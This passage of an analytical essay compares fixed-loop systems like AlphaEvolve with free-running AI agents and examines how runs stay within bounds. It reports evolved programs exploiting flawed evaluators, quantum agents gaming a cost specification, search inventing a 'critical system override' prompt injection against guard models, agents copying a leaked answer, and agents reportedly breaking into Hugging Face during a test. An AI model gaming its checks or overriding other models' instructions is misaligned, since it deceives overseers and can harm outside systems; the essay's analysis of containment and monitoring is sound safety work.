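Drexler's claim that "AGI agents offer no compelling value" is about unified agents, so AlphaEvolve's successes against older optimizers do not show whether it is true. His report's abstract describes agents as "a class of service-providing products", so an agent without a fixed loop could outperform AlphaEvolve and still be a service. That result would be evidence against Drexler's claim only if the agent won because its goal or period of operation was open-ended.

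### Gwern's argument for agents

The essayist Gwern makes the opposing case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In Gwern's terms, a tool AI only classifies, predicts or recommends, and people decide what to do with the output, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern expects competition to favor agents, partly because they save human time and become more intelligent than tools.

The point about human time rests on Amdahl's law. If human work takes up a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If a trading program's human supervisor accounts for half of the delay, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor. The supervisor may also stop improving the program's decisions. When people and chess programs played as teams,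 the people at first improved on the program's choices, but from around 2007, by Gwern's estimate, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Gwern gives more weight to the point about intelligence. Some data are much more informative than others, so a system that can choose its data can learn faster than one that can't. An agent can also decide which parts of an input to examine closely, how much computation to use on a question, which training settings to use and which experiment to run next. Gwern counts all of these as actions and argues that the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it to make these choices well, so agents should be better than tools even at prediction.

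Some of the evidence comes from statistics, where a trial whose organizers look at the results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the measurements that a fixed-size trial needs. The advantage can be much larger. Suppose a program fails only on inputs from a certain size upward, and there are 1,024 possibilities for that size. An agent that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the size in ten tests, while one that has to choose all its tests in advance needs about a thousand.

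Gwern adds a "trivial proof" that an agent can match any tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. The agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

### What this means for a fixed loop

AlphaEvolve has some of the advantages that Gwern attributes to agents. It tests thousands of programs without human approval, and earlier scores influence which programs it builds on. But every candidate goes through the same evaluator. If a program is unexpectedly slow, an agent without a fixed loop can write a small test to find out why, look up a relevant theorem, or switch to another approach, while AlphaEvolve's loop has no step for any of these.

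By Amdahl's law, speeding up the work between runs would usually save the most time. Suppose experts spend twelve weeks revising the goal and the evaluator, and the runs take one week. Even an infinitely fast search would shorten the project by less than 8%, while an agent that took over half of the experts' work would shorten it by up to 46%. Gwern's economic argument therefore implies more pressure to let AI systems formulate problems and write evaluators than to replace the loop. Drexler expected less pressure to hand over the highest-level decisions. Section 27 of his report is titled "Competitive pressures provide little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems". Writing an evaluator falls between a strategic decision and routine work, because a badly chosen score can misdirect a whole run.

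The trivial proof shows only that an agent with more freedom can do at least as much. Customers also care about cost, predictability and ease of testing. An AI system can also do more than give advice without pursuing an open-ended goal. Trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, yet their owners tightly restrict what they can do. An agent that selects its own training examples can still have a single task and a deadline. Most of Gwern's examples involve freedom to choose the method, which a service can have, rather than freedom to choose the goal.

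### Agent teams on quantum algorithms

In November 2026 DeepMind reported using agents that work without a fixed loop to make algorithms more efficient, a task that also suits AlphaEvolve. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used teams of Gemini 4 agents to find better programs for quantum computers, which store information in qubits instead of ordinary bits. An ordinary computer can simulate only small or specially restricted quantum programs, so an evaluator cannot check a program that needs thousands of qubits by running it. The agents instead had to prove each program correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

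The researchers set the problem and the test. For each task they wrote a specification in Lean that stated what the program had to do, how large its error could be and how to count its cost. The agents had to fill in the program, its claimed cost and the proofs. A separate verifier checked that they had done this without changing the theorems, definitions or permitted axioms.

The search had no prescribed procedure. Each researcher set up a team as they liked, from a single agent improving one candidate to a hierarchy in which agents worked on different subroutines. The prompts gave general instructions to optimize, without ideas for the particular problem. The agents worked out which algorithms to try, and could use algebra, simulation and numerical optimization. Teams shared verified programs, reusable proofs and failed approaches on a wiki, and discussed unproven ideas in virtual conferences.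 Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that these conferences took place every four hours.

For four of the five problems, the quantity to minimize is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that requires a lot of resources on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Problem | Earlier cost | Agents' cost | Reduction |
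|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a routine for loading numbers into a quantum state | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| How hydrogen fuel slows down particles in nuclear fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

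The fifth problem was to search an unsorted list with several queries at once. The agents reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57, though in the simplest cases they only matched the best published methods.

The fusion result came mainly from one substantial idea. The earlier program described electrons by their momenta, so applying the forces between particles took a lot of computation. The agents' program converts this description to positions on a grid, applies the forces there and converts back. On the grid it can also use the rule that no more than two electrons can occupy the same point. Together these changes cut the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates.

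The baselines for the scientific problems look fair. For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues first used newer implementation techniques to cut the published resource estimate by about half. Measured against the published estimate, the reduction would have been about fivefold instead of 2.5-fold. The arcsine baseline is weaker because it comes from a 2018 paper.

Shirobokov and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as an example of a system with a single search loop, but their main text does not report running it on any of the five problems. A user could try this with the Lean verifier as the evaluator and the cost as the score. But a new program gets no score until its proof is complete, so the loop has little to select between during a long proof. An agent can prove one small result at a time and use Lean's error messages to see what is missing. An AlphaEvolve user could give partial credit for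 intermediate results, but would have to know in advance which ones a new algorithm needs.

This advantage explains little of the largest number in the table. The agents worked on arcsine in two phases. In the first, they used only restricted circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and reduced the cost by a factor of about 260. Formal proofs became essential only in the second phase, which lowered the cost by another 11%. AlphaEvolve could have worked on the first phase with an ordinary evaluator. РБК-Украина's *От квантовых алгоритмов до термоядерного синтеза*, a Ukrainian press report, describes a demonstration in which the model Gemini 4 Argon also reduced the cost of arcsine by a factor of more than 100. The agent teams used a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, so comparing the two results does not show how much the teams added.

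Shirobokov and colleagues traced the ideas behind each verified improvement on the three scientific problems to their sources. On average, 61% of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. The share from other teams was smallest on the fusion problem, at 13%, and largest on the enzyme problem, at 63%, although fusion had the largest gain and enzyme the smallest. Teams therefore used one another's ideas, but these figures do not measure how much worse the teams would have done alone.

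According to Infobae, the researchers also credit the results to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and the design of the teams. Infobae notes that the figures come from the company. DeepMind has published the specifications and the verified programs, so outsiders can check the proofs, but judging whether a baseline is fair takes a specialist.

The results suggest that free-running agents can do very well when each program must come with a proof. They do not show that unified agents have compelling value. The agents chose their own methods, but people had set the goal and the test, and no single agent had to carry a project through. On the light-sensitive molecule, the lead passed from one team to another eight times, and the final program combined techniques from three teams. Progress accumulated mostly in a shared record that people could read, which is close to the engineering library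 that Drexler considered acceptable.

### Proofs and other work without a useful score

Agents may well have an advantage over AlphaEvolve in mathematical proofs. The Ramsey bounds that AlphaEvolve improved were lower bounds, which need only one example, and a program can search for that example by counting how many forbidden groups remain. An upper bound requires an argument about every possible party of a given size. An argument with one gap may be nearly finished or worthless, and it is hard to write an evaluator that distinguishes the two cases.

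Aletheia, another DeepMind system, accepts or rejects solutions instead of scoring them. One component proposes a solution, a second checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker accepts it or the attempts run out. Aletheia can also search the web and report that it cannot solve a problem. It still repeats a cycle, but a much looser one than AlphaEvolve's, because its checker is a language model that reads an argument. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that Aletheia produced all the mathematical content of one research paper in arithmetic geometry, using methods from a field that the project's researchers did not know well.

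Aletheia was much less successful when DeepMind ran it in December 2025 on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as unsolved. Only 6.5% of its answers were useful. Even a low success rate can be worthwhile on open problems, but somebody has to find the good answers among the bad ones. AlphaEvolve's users rarely have to do this for mathematical constructions, since a short program can reject the failures. With web access, Aletheia invented fewer sources but sometimes misrepresented the contents of real ones.

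Lean removes much of this burden when people can state the goal formally. In November 2026 DeepMind announced that agents had verified the core code of the Signal Protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean during the four-week project. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents marked about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, the system proved in both cases that the copy was insecure. The project was a bounded job with a definite result, even though a single number would not have been a useful score for it.

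Agents can also look for problems worth solving. In another demonstration described by РБК-Украина, Gemini 4 Argon spent 11 hours examining a software project of about 205,000 lines without human help. It suggested six improvements, two of which passed human review. One sped up the software's loading by 21%. An AlphaEvolve user would have had to know where to look, because they would have had to mark the relevant code and write an evaluator first. With Gemini 4 Argon, people instead had to review all six suggestions.

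However, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that simpler loops can also produce proofs. An exact proof checker seems to matter at least as much as letting an agent choose its own steps.

### A test of hypothesis-driven search

An evolutionary loop doesn't require the model to understand why a change works. A scientist normally forms a hypothesis, predicts a result and learns from being wrong. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to work this way and set out to show that it could compete with evolutionary search. The first draft appeared in August 2026, but by the November revision Smith's own experiments had overturned the premise.

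The task was to write a program that finds patterns in DNA. Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by attaching to DNA, each at sites that share a short pattern. The program receives about 200 stretches of DNA where one of these proteins attaches and must find its pattern. The main measure is the chance that the pattern fits a real site better than a decoy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

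In each iteration the agent wrote down a hypothesis, predicted a score, changed the program, tested it and explained any difference from the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent received a new way of framing the problem, inspired by an unrelated field such as architecture. The resulting program scored 0.842 on average across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool STREME, and ran 11 times faster.

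Smith then removed parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered. Every version used the same model, GLM-4.7, and the same training cases. Smith ran each one ten times and compared the results after 15 iterations. Smith also collected 202 independent attempts, in which a fresh agent tried once and stopped, and calculated how well the best of 15 such attempts would do on average. Finally, Smith ran three open evolutionary frameworks on the task. The table shows average training scores where the conditions matched, and the best result on 53 proteins tested separately.

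| Method | Training score | Best score in the separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Independent attempts | 0.846 (best of 15) | 0.876 (best of 197) |
| OpenEvolve | Not matched | 0.862 |
| CodeEvolve | Not matched | 0.862 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Not matched | 0.852–0.856 |

In training, the full procedure did worse than independent attempts, even though it used about 111 million tokens (word fragments) per run and 15 independent attempts used about 15 million. The agents' actual scores fell within their predicted ranges only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. The minimal prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline program and the last attempt. It clearly did best in training, but its lead disappeared in the separate test.

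Smith concludes that these systems succeed by sampling what the model already learned, selecting the best results and recombining them, as evolutionary loops do. This agrees with the strong results that Gideoni and colleagues got from simple sampling. But the study covers only one task and one fairly modest model, and a stronger model might make better use of hypotheses.

The separate test cannot rank the methods either. Each figure is the best of a different number of programs, and Smith used the test results to identify the best ones. A user would normally choose the program with the highest training score, but that program often did badly in the separate test. On this task, knowing when to stop mattered more than the choice between an agent and a loop. The final programs from the evolutionary frameworks had training scores near 1.0, but in the separate test they scored 0.58 to 0.60 or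 found no pattern at all. One agent's program fell from 0.844 to 0.699 in the separate test while its training score was still rising.

The agents and evolutionary frameworks also had different budgets. OpenEvolve reached its best result after about 1,000 evaluations, whereas Smith compared the agents after 15 iterations of 15 to 20 minutes each. An equal budget is hard to define, because matching the number of evaluations favors agents, which do more work before each one, while matching the number of tokens favors a loop that makes many short calls. If a loop uses 10,000 tokens per proposal, it can make 100 proposals with the million tokens that one of Smith's independent attempts used.

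Smith's results are weak evidence against Gwern, because the full procedure gave the agent less freedom than the minimal prompt did. The procedure fixed the order of the agent's steps, while the minimal prompt let it work in any way. All the agents could search the web and run a quick test before submitting a program, but none could choose which cases the evaluator scored. One result supports Gwern's emphasis on information. Among agents without the scientific procedure, those given results for each training case averaged 0.861, compared with 0.823 for those given little more than a single score.

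One reason to want a unified agent is that it could build up experience. But Smith also found that removing the agent's notes on what had worked, and why, did not lower its training score. Fifteen iterations is little time to build up experience, though, and the quantum teams did benefit from keeping a record of earlier work.

### Agents inside loops and loops inside agents

Many systems combine the two designs. An evolutionary loop can use an agent as its proposer, so each new candidate comes from a long working session instead of a single reply. Smith's minimal version was close to this, with an agent that worked on a program using whatever tools it chose and a separate validator that decided whether to keep the result.

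Smith also added agent-like features to CodeEvolve. In one version, each of its separate populations kept a record of hypotheses and plans. In another, the prompt only reframed the problem. One run of the second version produced the study's best program, which scored 0.882 in the separate test, but two repeats did not match it.

The loop is harder to bound when an agent proposes the programs. In AlphaEvolve, a limit on the number of programs also roughly limits the number of model calls, but an agent needs its own limit on time and tokens for each program. An agent with web access can also affect the outside world before any candidate exists, whereas a model that can only return edits has no effect until the loop runs its code. Smith cut the candidate programs off from the network but not the agents, and after a data leak two of the agents submitted copies of an earlier winner. The system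 can still be a service, but operators have to isolate the proposer as well as the programs it writes.

An agent can also call the loop as a tool, as a coding assistant does when it sets up an AlphaEvolve experiment. The loop is then still a service, because Drexler's definition allows the client to be another program. Each run has limits, but the whole project may not. An agent with access to a company's account could start one seven-day run after another and change the evaluator each time. If a person has given the agent one task, a total budget and a deadline, the agent and the loop together form a larger service that contains a smaller one. Without those limits, they could pursue an open-ended goal.

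DeepMind's quantum project has elements of both designs. Its verifier and its wiki of verified programs serve much the same purpose as AlphaEvolve's evaluator and database, but its agents choose their own steps and can call numerical optimizers when they need them. The agents therefore have the freedom over methods that Gwern considers valuable, while people set the goal, as Drexler wants. Maintaining that goal still takes work. Some agents lowered the official cost of a program without improving it by exploiting the way the specification counted one type of gate, and the specification had to change before the search could continue properly.

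## Whether a run stays within its bounds

A run can cross a limit by exploiting a badly written specification, as some of DeepMind's quantum agents did. It could also use too much computing power, last too long, get information its operators withheld, or change something outside the evaluation. The table lists the five bounds for a basic AlphaEvolve run.

| Bound | What enforces it | What would breach it |
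|---|---|---|
| Objective | The evaluator, and the code outside the editable blocks | A candidate gets a high score without solving the task |
| Compute | The loop's limit on the number of programs, and the evaluation machine's limits on each program | A candidate leaves processes running after its evaluation, or uses machines that nobody assigned to it |
| Time | The loop's limit on the length of the run, and the evaluator's limit for each program | The run continues past its limit |
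| Information | The prompt builder for the model, and file and network permissions for the candidate | A candidate reads stored answers or outside data |
| Effects on the world | The isolation of the evaluation machine, and people's decision whether to use the result | A candidate changes something outside the evaluation |

The language model enforces none of these bounds. In Google's commercial version, the loop's own code limits the number of programs and the length of the run. Nearly every other bound depends on the evaluator and the machine it runs on, both of which the user provides. How well a run is contained can therefore differ between customers who use the same loop and model.

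### Compute and time

A limit on the number of programs restricts total computing time only if each program's time is limited too. Suppose each program gets 100 seconds on one processor. Google's default of 100 programs then takes just under three hours of processor time, and the maximum of 100,000 takes almost four months. A program that started extra processes and left them running would use more than its allotted time. The loop's count of programs would not include those processes, so the evaluation machine has to stop them.

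The time limit is probably the hardest bound for a candidate to breach, because code outside the model checks the clock, but people can easily loosen it. Google Cloud describes AlphaEvolve as searching until it finds a solution that meets the user's targets. The search might never end if those targets are out of reach, so the run also needs a hard limit.

Even a hard limit applies only to one run, so a project can go on for as long as somebody finds the next run worthwhile. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues, describes a quick AlphaEvolve experiment that raised a bound on a mathematical constant from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other mathematicians then reached 0.9016 by a different method, so the team sensibly ran the search for several more hours and got 0.961.

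A tight time limit can also increase how much computing a run uses. On a similar problem, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the old record much sooner than runs with two, but they made more model calls in total.

### What the model already knows

Drexler argues that a system cannot use information it never received. This argument works well for a candidate program on an isolated machine, but less well for the language model that proposes such programs, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text before the run began.

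Georgiev and colleagues tested this on a problem related to the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. They didn't tell the model what the problem was, only that the score had something to do with number theory. The model still identified the Möbius function as important. This function depends on a number's prime factors and is central to the known solutions. The final score was 0.938, below the 0.993 that mathematicians achieved by similar means in the nineteenth century.

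Leaving information out of the prompt doesn't reliably keep it out of the run. On a famous inequality whose best function is a bell curve, the model produced the bell curve immediately or within two iterations, though on another solved inequality it did not seem to connect the problem with the literature.

Restricting the prompt can still be useful. When the researchers wanted a construction that worked for every size, they got better results by showing the model earlier solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to make it more likely to search for a general pattern.

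### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

The same study is the best public record of AlphaEvolve exploiting its evaluators, because the researchers set out to report every problem they tried, including ones they tried only briefly. They chose 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several.

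The runs used two main setups. In "search mode", each candidate was a search program with a time limit, as in the white paper. In "generalizer mode", the program had to produce solutions for many problem sizes, and its score was an average over those sizes. The table shows some of the successes and failures.

| Problem | Best result before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most points on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
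| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes (lower is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Largest volume that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes | About 1.77 | At least 1.81 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which no evenly spaced partial sum goes beyond ±2 | 1,160 | 200, or 380 after a hint |
| Exponent comparing the sizes of difference sets and sumsets | 1.2715 | About 1.21 |

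Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, though people who knew the subject always got much better results than those who did not. The grid result, for example, came after the researchers told the model that good solutions would be nearly symmetrical, with most of their points near the edge.

The researchers also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in a problem's setup. Selection alone can produce this without any intent to cheat, since it favors any program that happens to benefit from a flaw in the evaluator.

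### How a flaw became a high score

One of the 67 problems concerns triangles in graphs. The edge density of a large graph is the share of all pairs of points that are connected. Its triangle density is the share of all triples of points in which every pair is connected. The question is how low the triangle density can be for each edge density. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the exact answer.

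Each candidate program returned descriptions of 100 graphs. The evaluator calculated both densities for each graph, plotted the results as points, joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area under them. A smaller area earned a better score. Before long, programs were getting areas smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible.

The straight lines caused the error. Razborov's curve is a series of arches, so a line between the two ends of an arch passes below the arch, through combinations of densities that no graph can have.

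The first arch, for example, runs from an edge density of 1/2 to 2/3. If we divide the points of a graph into two equal groups and connect each point to every point outside its group, the edge density is 1/2 and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9, or about 0.222. Halfway between, at 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, while Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119. Over the whole arch, the area under the line is about 5% too small. A program could therefore improve its score by leaving gaps in the right places, and the evolved programs spaced their graphs to cut off as much of the arches as possible.

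The researchers repaired the evaluator using two facts. Removing edges never creates triangles, so the minimum triangle density cannot be higher at a lower edge density. Adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, and counted only the area below all of these lines.

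In the example, the new evaluator gives 0.222 at an edge density of 7/12, well above the true minimum. A program can lower this number only by supplying a real graph with a nearby density. The new evaluator is less accurate for a small set of graphs, but its errors always worsen the candidate's score. With this change, the search converged on the correct curve.

The researchers caught the mistake because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, an area slightly below the previous best would have looked like a new record.

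### Other leaks in the evaluator

The search went wrong in a similar way on the team's first problem. The model could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated certain integrals numerically. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions, and the evaluator's estimates for these were so wrong that they produced impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant over intervals of equal length. The evaluator can calculate the relevant integrals of such functions exactly, which removes the errors that inflated the scores.

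Many evaluators are vulnerable because they test a condition at only a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. A function that must be positive may dip below zero between these points. Using more points or exact arithmetic reduces the risk but takes longer. For the uncertainty inequality, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions.

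The researchers also prevented some exploits in advance. One task was to arrange infinitely long cylinders so that each touched all the others. Two nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where rounding errors matter more, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie inside a cube with side length 100.

An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing even when its calculations are correct. For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt called for a way to tile grids of any size, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square sizes. The best programs were optimal for those sizes and inconsistent for others.

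A surprising score can come from the researchers' misunderstanding of the problem rather than a faulty evaluator. In a problem about polynomials, the search kept falling short of the result the researchers thought was possible. When they looked at its best polynomials, they realized they had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. This led them to conjecture two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

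### Programs that manipulated other models

In two further experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the candidate programs call language models while they ran. The first was a guessing game in which a program earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden mathematical function. It could spend one unit to learn the function's value at a point, or ten to put a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function.

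Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers used a very cheap model for it. They instructed it never to reveal the whole function, but the search found questions that made it do so. For example, when asked whether the function was periodic, the oracle might begin its answer by writing out the formula. Selection among the best programs then depended on how quickly they triggered this mistake.

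The researchers solved the problem by accepting only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and treating any other reply as "yes". Each question could then reveal at most one bit of information, no matter how a program worded it. Unlike the original instruction, this limit held whether or not the oracle followed it, which supports Drexler's view that people can limit a system by restricting what crosses its boundary. The oracle's answers were still often wrong, which the new rule could not fix.

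The second experiment was a logic puzzle with $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. Three cheap language models played guards who told the truth or lied according to different rules. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Within minutes, the search found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions.

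Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The model then proposed prompt injection, giving another language model text that overrides its instructions. One resulting question claimed that a system error required the guard to tell the truth, and it averaged $103. The final version announced a "critical system override" and earned $110 every time.

The score did not reveal the exploit, because an honest strategy with competent guards would also have earned $110. The explanations that the model wrote alongside its code did reveal it. In them, the model identified the guards as the weak point and suggested attacking them, so the exploit was more than a lucky mutation. A capable proposer can therefore find some exploits much faster than random chance would predict. The model also used a skill that has little to do with logic puzzles, which is the concern about unused abilities in a general model.

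### A classifier for Gemini

A safety project at Google DeepMind shows what can happen when the evaluator covers only part of the real task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) reports on ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt, which takes far less compute than having a second language model examine every request.

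Existing probes did badly on long prompts. If a probe averages its score over a whole prompt, a 100-word request for an attack barely changes the average for a 100,000-word document. Another common design, the attention probe, gives some parts of the prompt more weight than others, but it raised too many false alarms on long prompts. The researchers designed several alternatives by hand and had AlphaEvolve search for new designs, starting from an attention probe.

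AlphaEvolve's score combined the rates of false alarms and missed attacks. The researchers used AlphaEvolve early in the project, when they weighted errors somewhat differently than they did later. Their final test measured nine kinds of error. The validation data, which they used to set the probes' thresholds, covered only two. Four kinds, including both that involved long prompts, appeared in neither the training data nor the validation data.

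One reason for leaving out long prompts was that training on them would have cost more than ten times as much and made the AlphaEvolve runs much more expensive. A tighter compute budget can thus weaken the bound on the objective, because the cheapest tests may omit the conditions that matter most.

In this case the search still produced something useful. One of AlphaEvolve's probes did better than the other baselines in more than 95% of random resamplings of the data (a bootstrap probability above 95%). However, the researchers designed their "selected probe" themselves, and it takes almost the same amount of compute to run as AlphaEvolve's. The researchers' findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, although determined attackers who adapt their prompts can still often get past such defenses.

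Kramár and colleagues also report early success in using AlphaEvolve for adaptive red teaming, which tests a defense by searching for attacks that beat it. Because the user has asked for a successful attack, the output can be dangerous even if the evaluator is flawless and the run stays within every limit, so somebody has to control who receives it.

### Wrong results and outside effects

All these exploits produced wrong or misleading results inside the evaluation. The triangle programs did not touch the evaluator's code, and the puzzle programs manipulated only models that the researchers had set up for them. Such results can do harm only if somebody believes or uses them, so people have a chance to catch them first. But an outside effect, such as a message to a stranger's server, happens during the run, and discarding the candidate afterwards does not undo it.

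The mathematics study describes no outside effects, but this is only weak evidence that loops stay within their bounds, because internet access would not help a program pack cubes. A better test would let candidates score higher by reaching outside the evaluation machine, for example by putting the answers on a neighboring one, and would record every attempt.

In Smith's DNA experiments, two agents copied an earlier winner after a data leak. This came closer to breaching the information bound, but those agents had web access.

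A far more serious case came from outside evolutionary search. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July, apparently to learn how the test scored them. Those agents could use tools and choose their own steps, and their task already involved attacking computers. In AlphaEvolve's basic loop, the model returns an edit and stops, so it cannot try one way around a restriction, look at the result and try another within the same call.

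Over many model calls, the search could make repeated attempts to get around a restriction. If a candidate program tries to open a network connection and fails, the error message may appear in a later prompt, and the model can then propose a different method. Selection will favor these attempts only if they raise the score. An operator can make them less likely by giving a very low score to any program that tries to connect, and by pausing the run until somebody has looked at the code.

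The puzzle experiment shows that the two kinds of failure may differ only in what the program is connected to. The question that overrode the guards' instructions was harmless because the guards were part of the evaluation. If the program had been connected to another company's customer service system, the same text would have been an attack on that system, and the model would have needed no new ability to write it.

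### Variants that loosen a bound

Some versions of the loop relax a bound to get better results. DeepEvolve adds "deep research" to AlphaEvolve's design, in which a language model looks up and reads sources before it proposes a change. The model then has information that the user did not select, and a web page could contain instructions aimed at language models. The search queries also have a small effect outside the run, since whoever receives them can learn what the run is about.

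A candidate program that calls a language model needs a network connection unless the model runs on the evaluation machine, though an operator can restrict the connection to a single address. In the guessing game, programs could also run code that a model wrote for them during the evaluation. Checking a candidate's source code in advance cannot catch anything dangerous in that code, because it has not been written yet, so only isolating the machine can contain it.

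General network access during evaluation would put the bounds on information, effects and compute all at risk, because a candidate program could download a known solution, send data elsewhere or use computing power on other machines. If a task needs outside data, an operator can usually download it beforehand and give the candidate a read-only copy.

Georgiev and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve could eventually set its own search parameters. Letting it set how parents are sampled would be fairly harmless, but the compute bound would be weaker if it could also set how long each program runs. Other variants change the proposer's weights, which makes Drexler's separation between building a system and using it less strict.

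### Checking results and steering a run

People can review a result before they rely on it. The most useful checks use a different method from the evaluator's, because a check that used the same method would repeat its mistakes. After some runs, the mathematicians tested the winning objects on a much finer set of points than the search had used. For some constructions in three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for their size, and the mathematicians checked it against the actual sizes for several prime numbers. In one case they had a third system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check.

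This chain of checks did not work on harder cases. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers had to check the argument by hand. The most novel results may therefore take the most human time to review.

Waiting until the end also wastes a run that went wrong early. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets people follow a run and change its direction. A user can suggest an idea in ordinary language, merge the ideas of several programs or ban a line of programs from further development. The user can also slow the loop down or approve each step.

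Before building it, Liang and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and researchers, who explored a finished ShinkaEvolve run. Even the run's 50 programs overwhelmed them. They could see the code and the scores, but often couldn't tell what the idea behind a program was or how it differed from the others. One of the paper's coauthors, who had six years of experience in competitive programming, routinely copied programs into ChatGPT to find out what they did.

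At one minute per program, a person would need about 42 working weeks to read the 100,000 candidates of the largest AlphaEvolve run. This is a problem for the argument that loops are safe because people can read what they produce. EvoMaestro addresses it by highlighting programs that seem to deserve attention and summarizing the strategies in the population. In a study with 12 participants, people understood a run better and had a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro than with ShinkaEvolve's own interface.

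Someone watching closely could have stopped the triangle search as soon as the area became impossibly small, or banned the puzzle programs that announced a system override. But an exploit is harder to notice than a bad idea, because its high score makes it look worth keeping. EvoMaestro's explanations of the code also come from a language model. If that model misses the same flaw as the proposer, the user may get a clear and convincing explanation of a program that does not work.

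## Loops that improve the systems they run on

A run can stay within all its limits and still produce something that people use to build a better system for the next run. Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the model that writes AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, and to change the design of its own AI chips.

In the abstract of his 2019 report, Drexler predicted "recursive improvement of AI technologies in distributed systems" rather than self-improvement inside a single opaque agent. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini fits this prediction well so far, but several newer loops fit it less well because they retrain their own model or rewrite their own code during the search.

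### A faster kernel for Gemini

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two large matrices. A matrix multiplication kernel splits the matrices into tiles and works through them one at a time. Tiles that are too small make the chip spend too much time moving data, and tiles that are too large do not fit into its fast memory. Engineers at Google had two ways to choose the size. They could run a program that tried many sizes, but this interrupted their work and had to be repeated for every new matrix shape. Or they could write a rule by hand, which required detailed knowledge of the kernel, the chip and the compiler.

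Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. A candidate could change only the tile sizes, so a bad one could slow the multiplication but not make its result wrong. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, used half the shapes in the search and kept the other half for testing. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering according to the white paper, but weeks according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues. According to both, the automated search took days.

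From the two percentages, we can estimate that this kernel took up roughly a twentieth of the training time. If a kernel accounts for a share f of the total and becomes s times as fast, the total falls by f(1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23, the kernel's own running time falls by 18.7%, so f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If "23%" instead means that the running time fell by 23%, f is 4.3%. The 1% is also rounded, and if the true value is between 0.5% and 1.5%, f is between 2.7% and 8% with s = 1.23.

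This share limits the possible gain from speeding up the same kernel. The table shows the effect of repeated 23% speedups, assuming the share starts at 5.3%.

| Successive 23% speedups of the kernel | Original training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| No limit | 5.3% |

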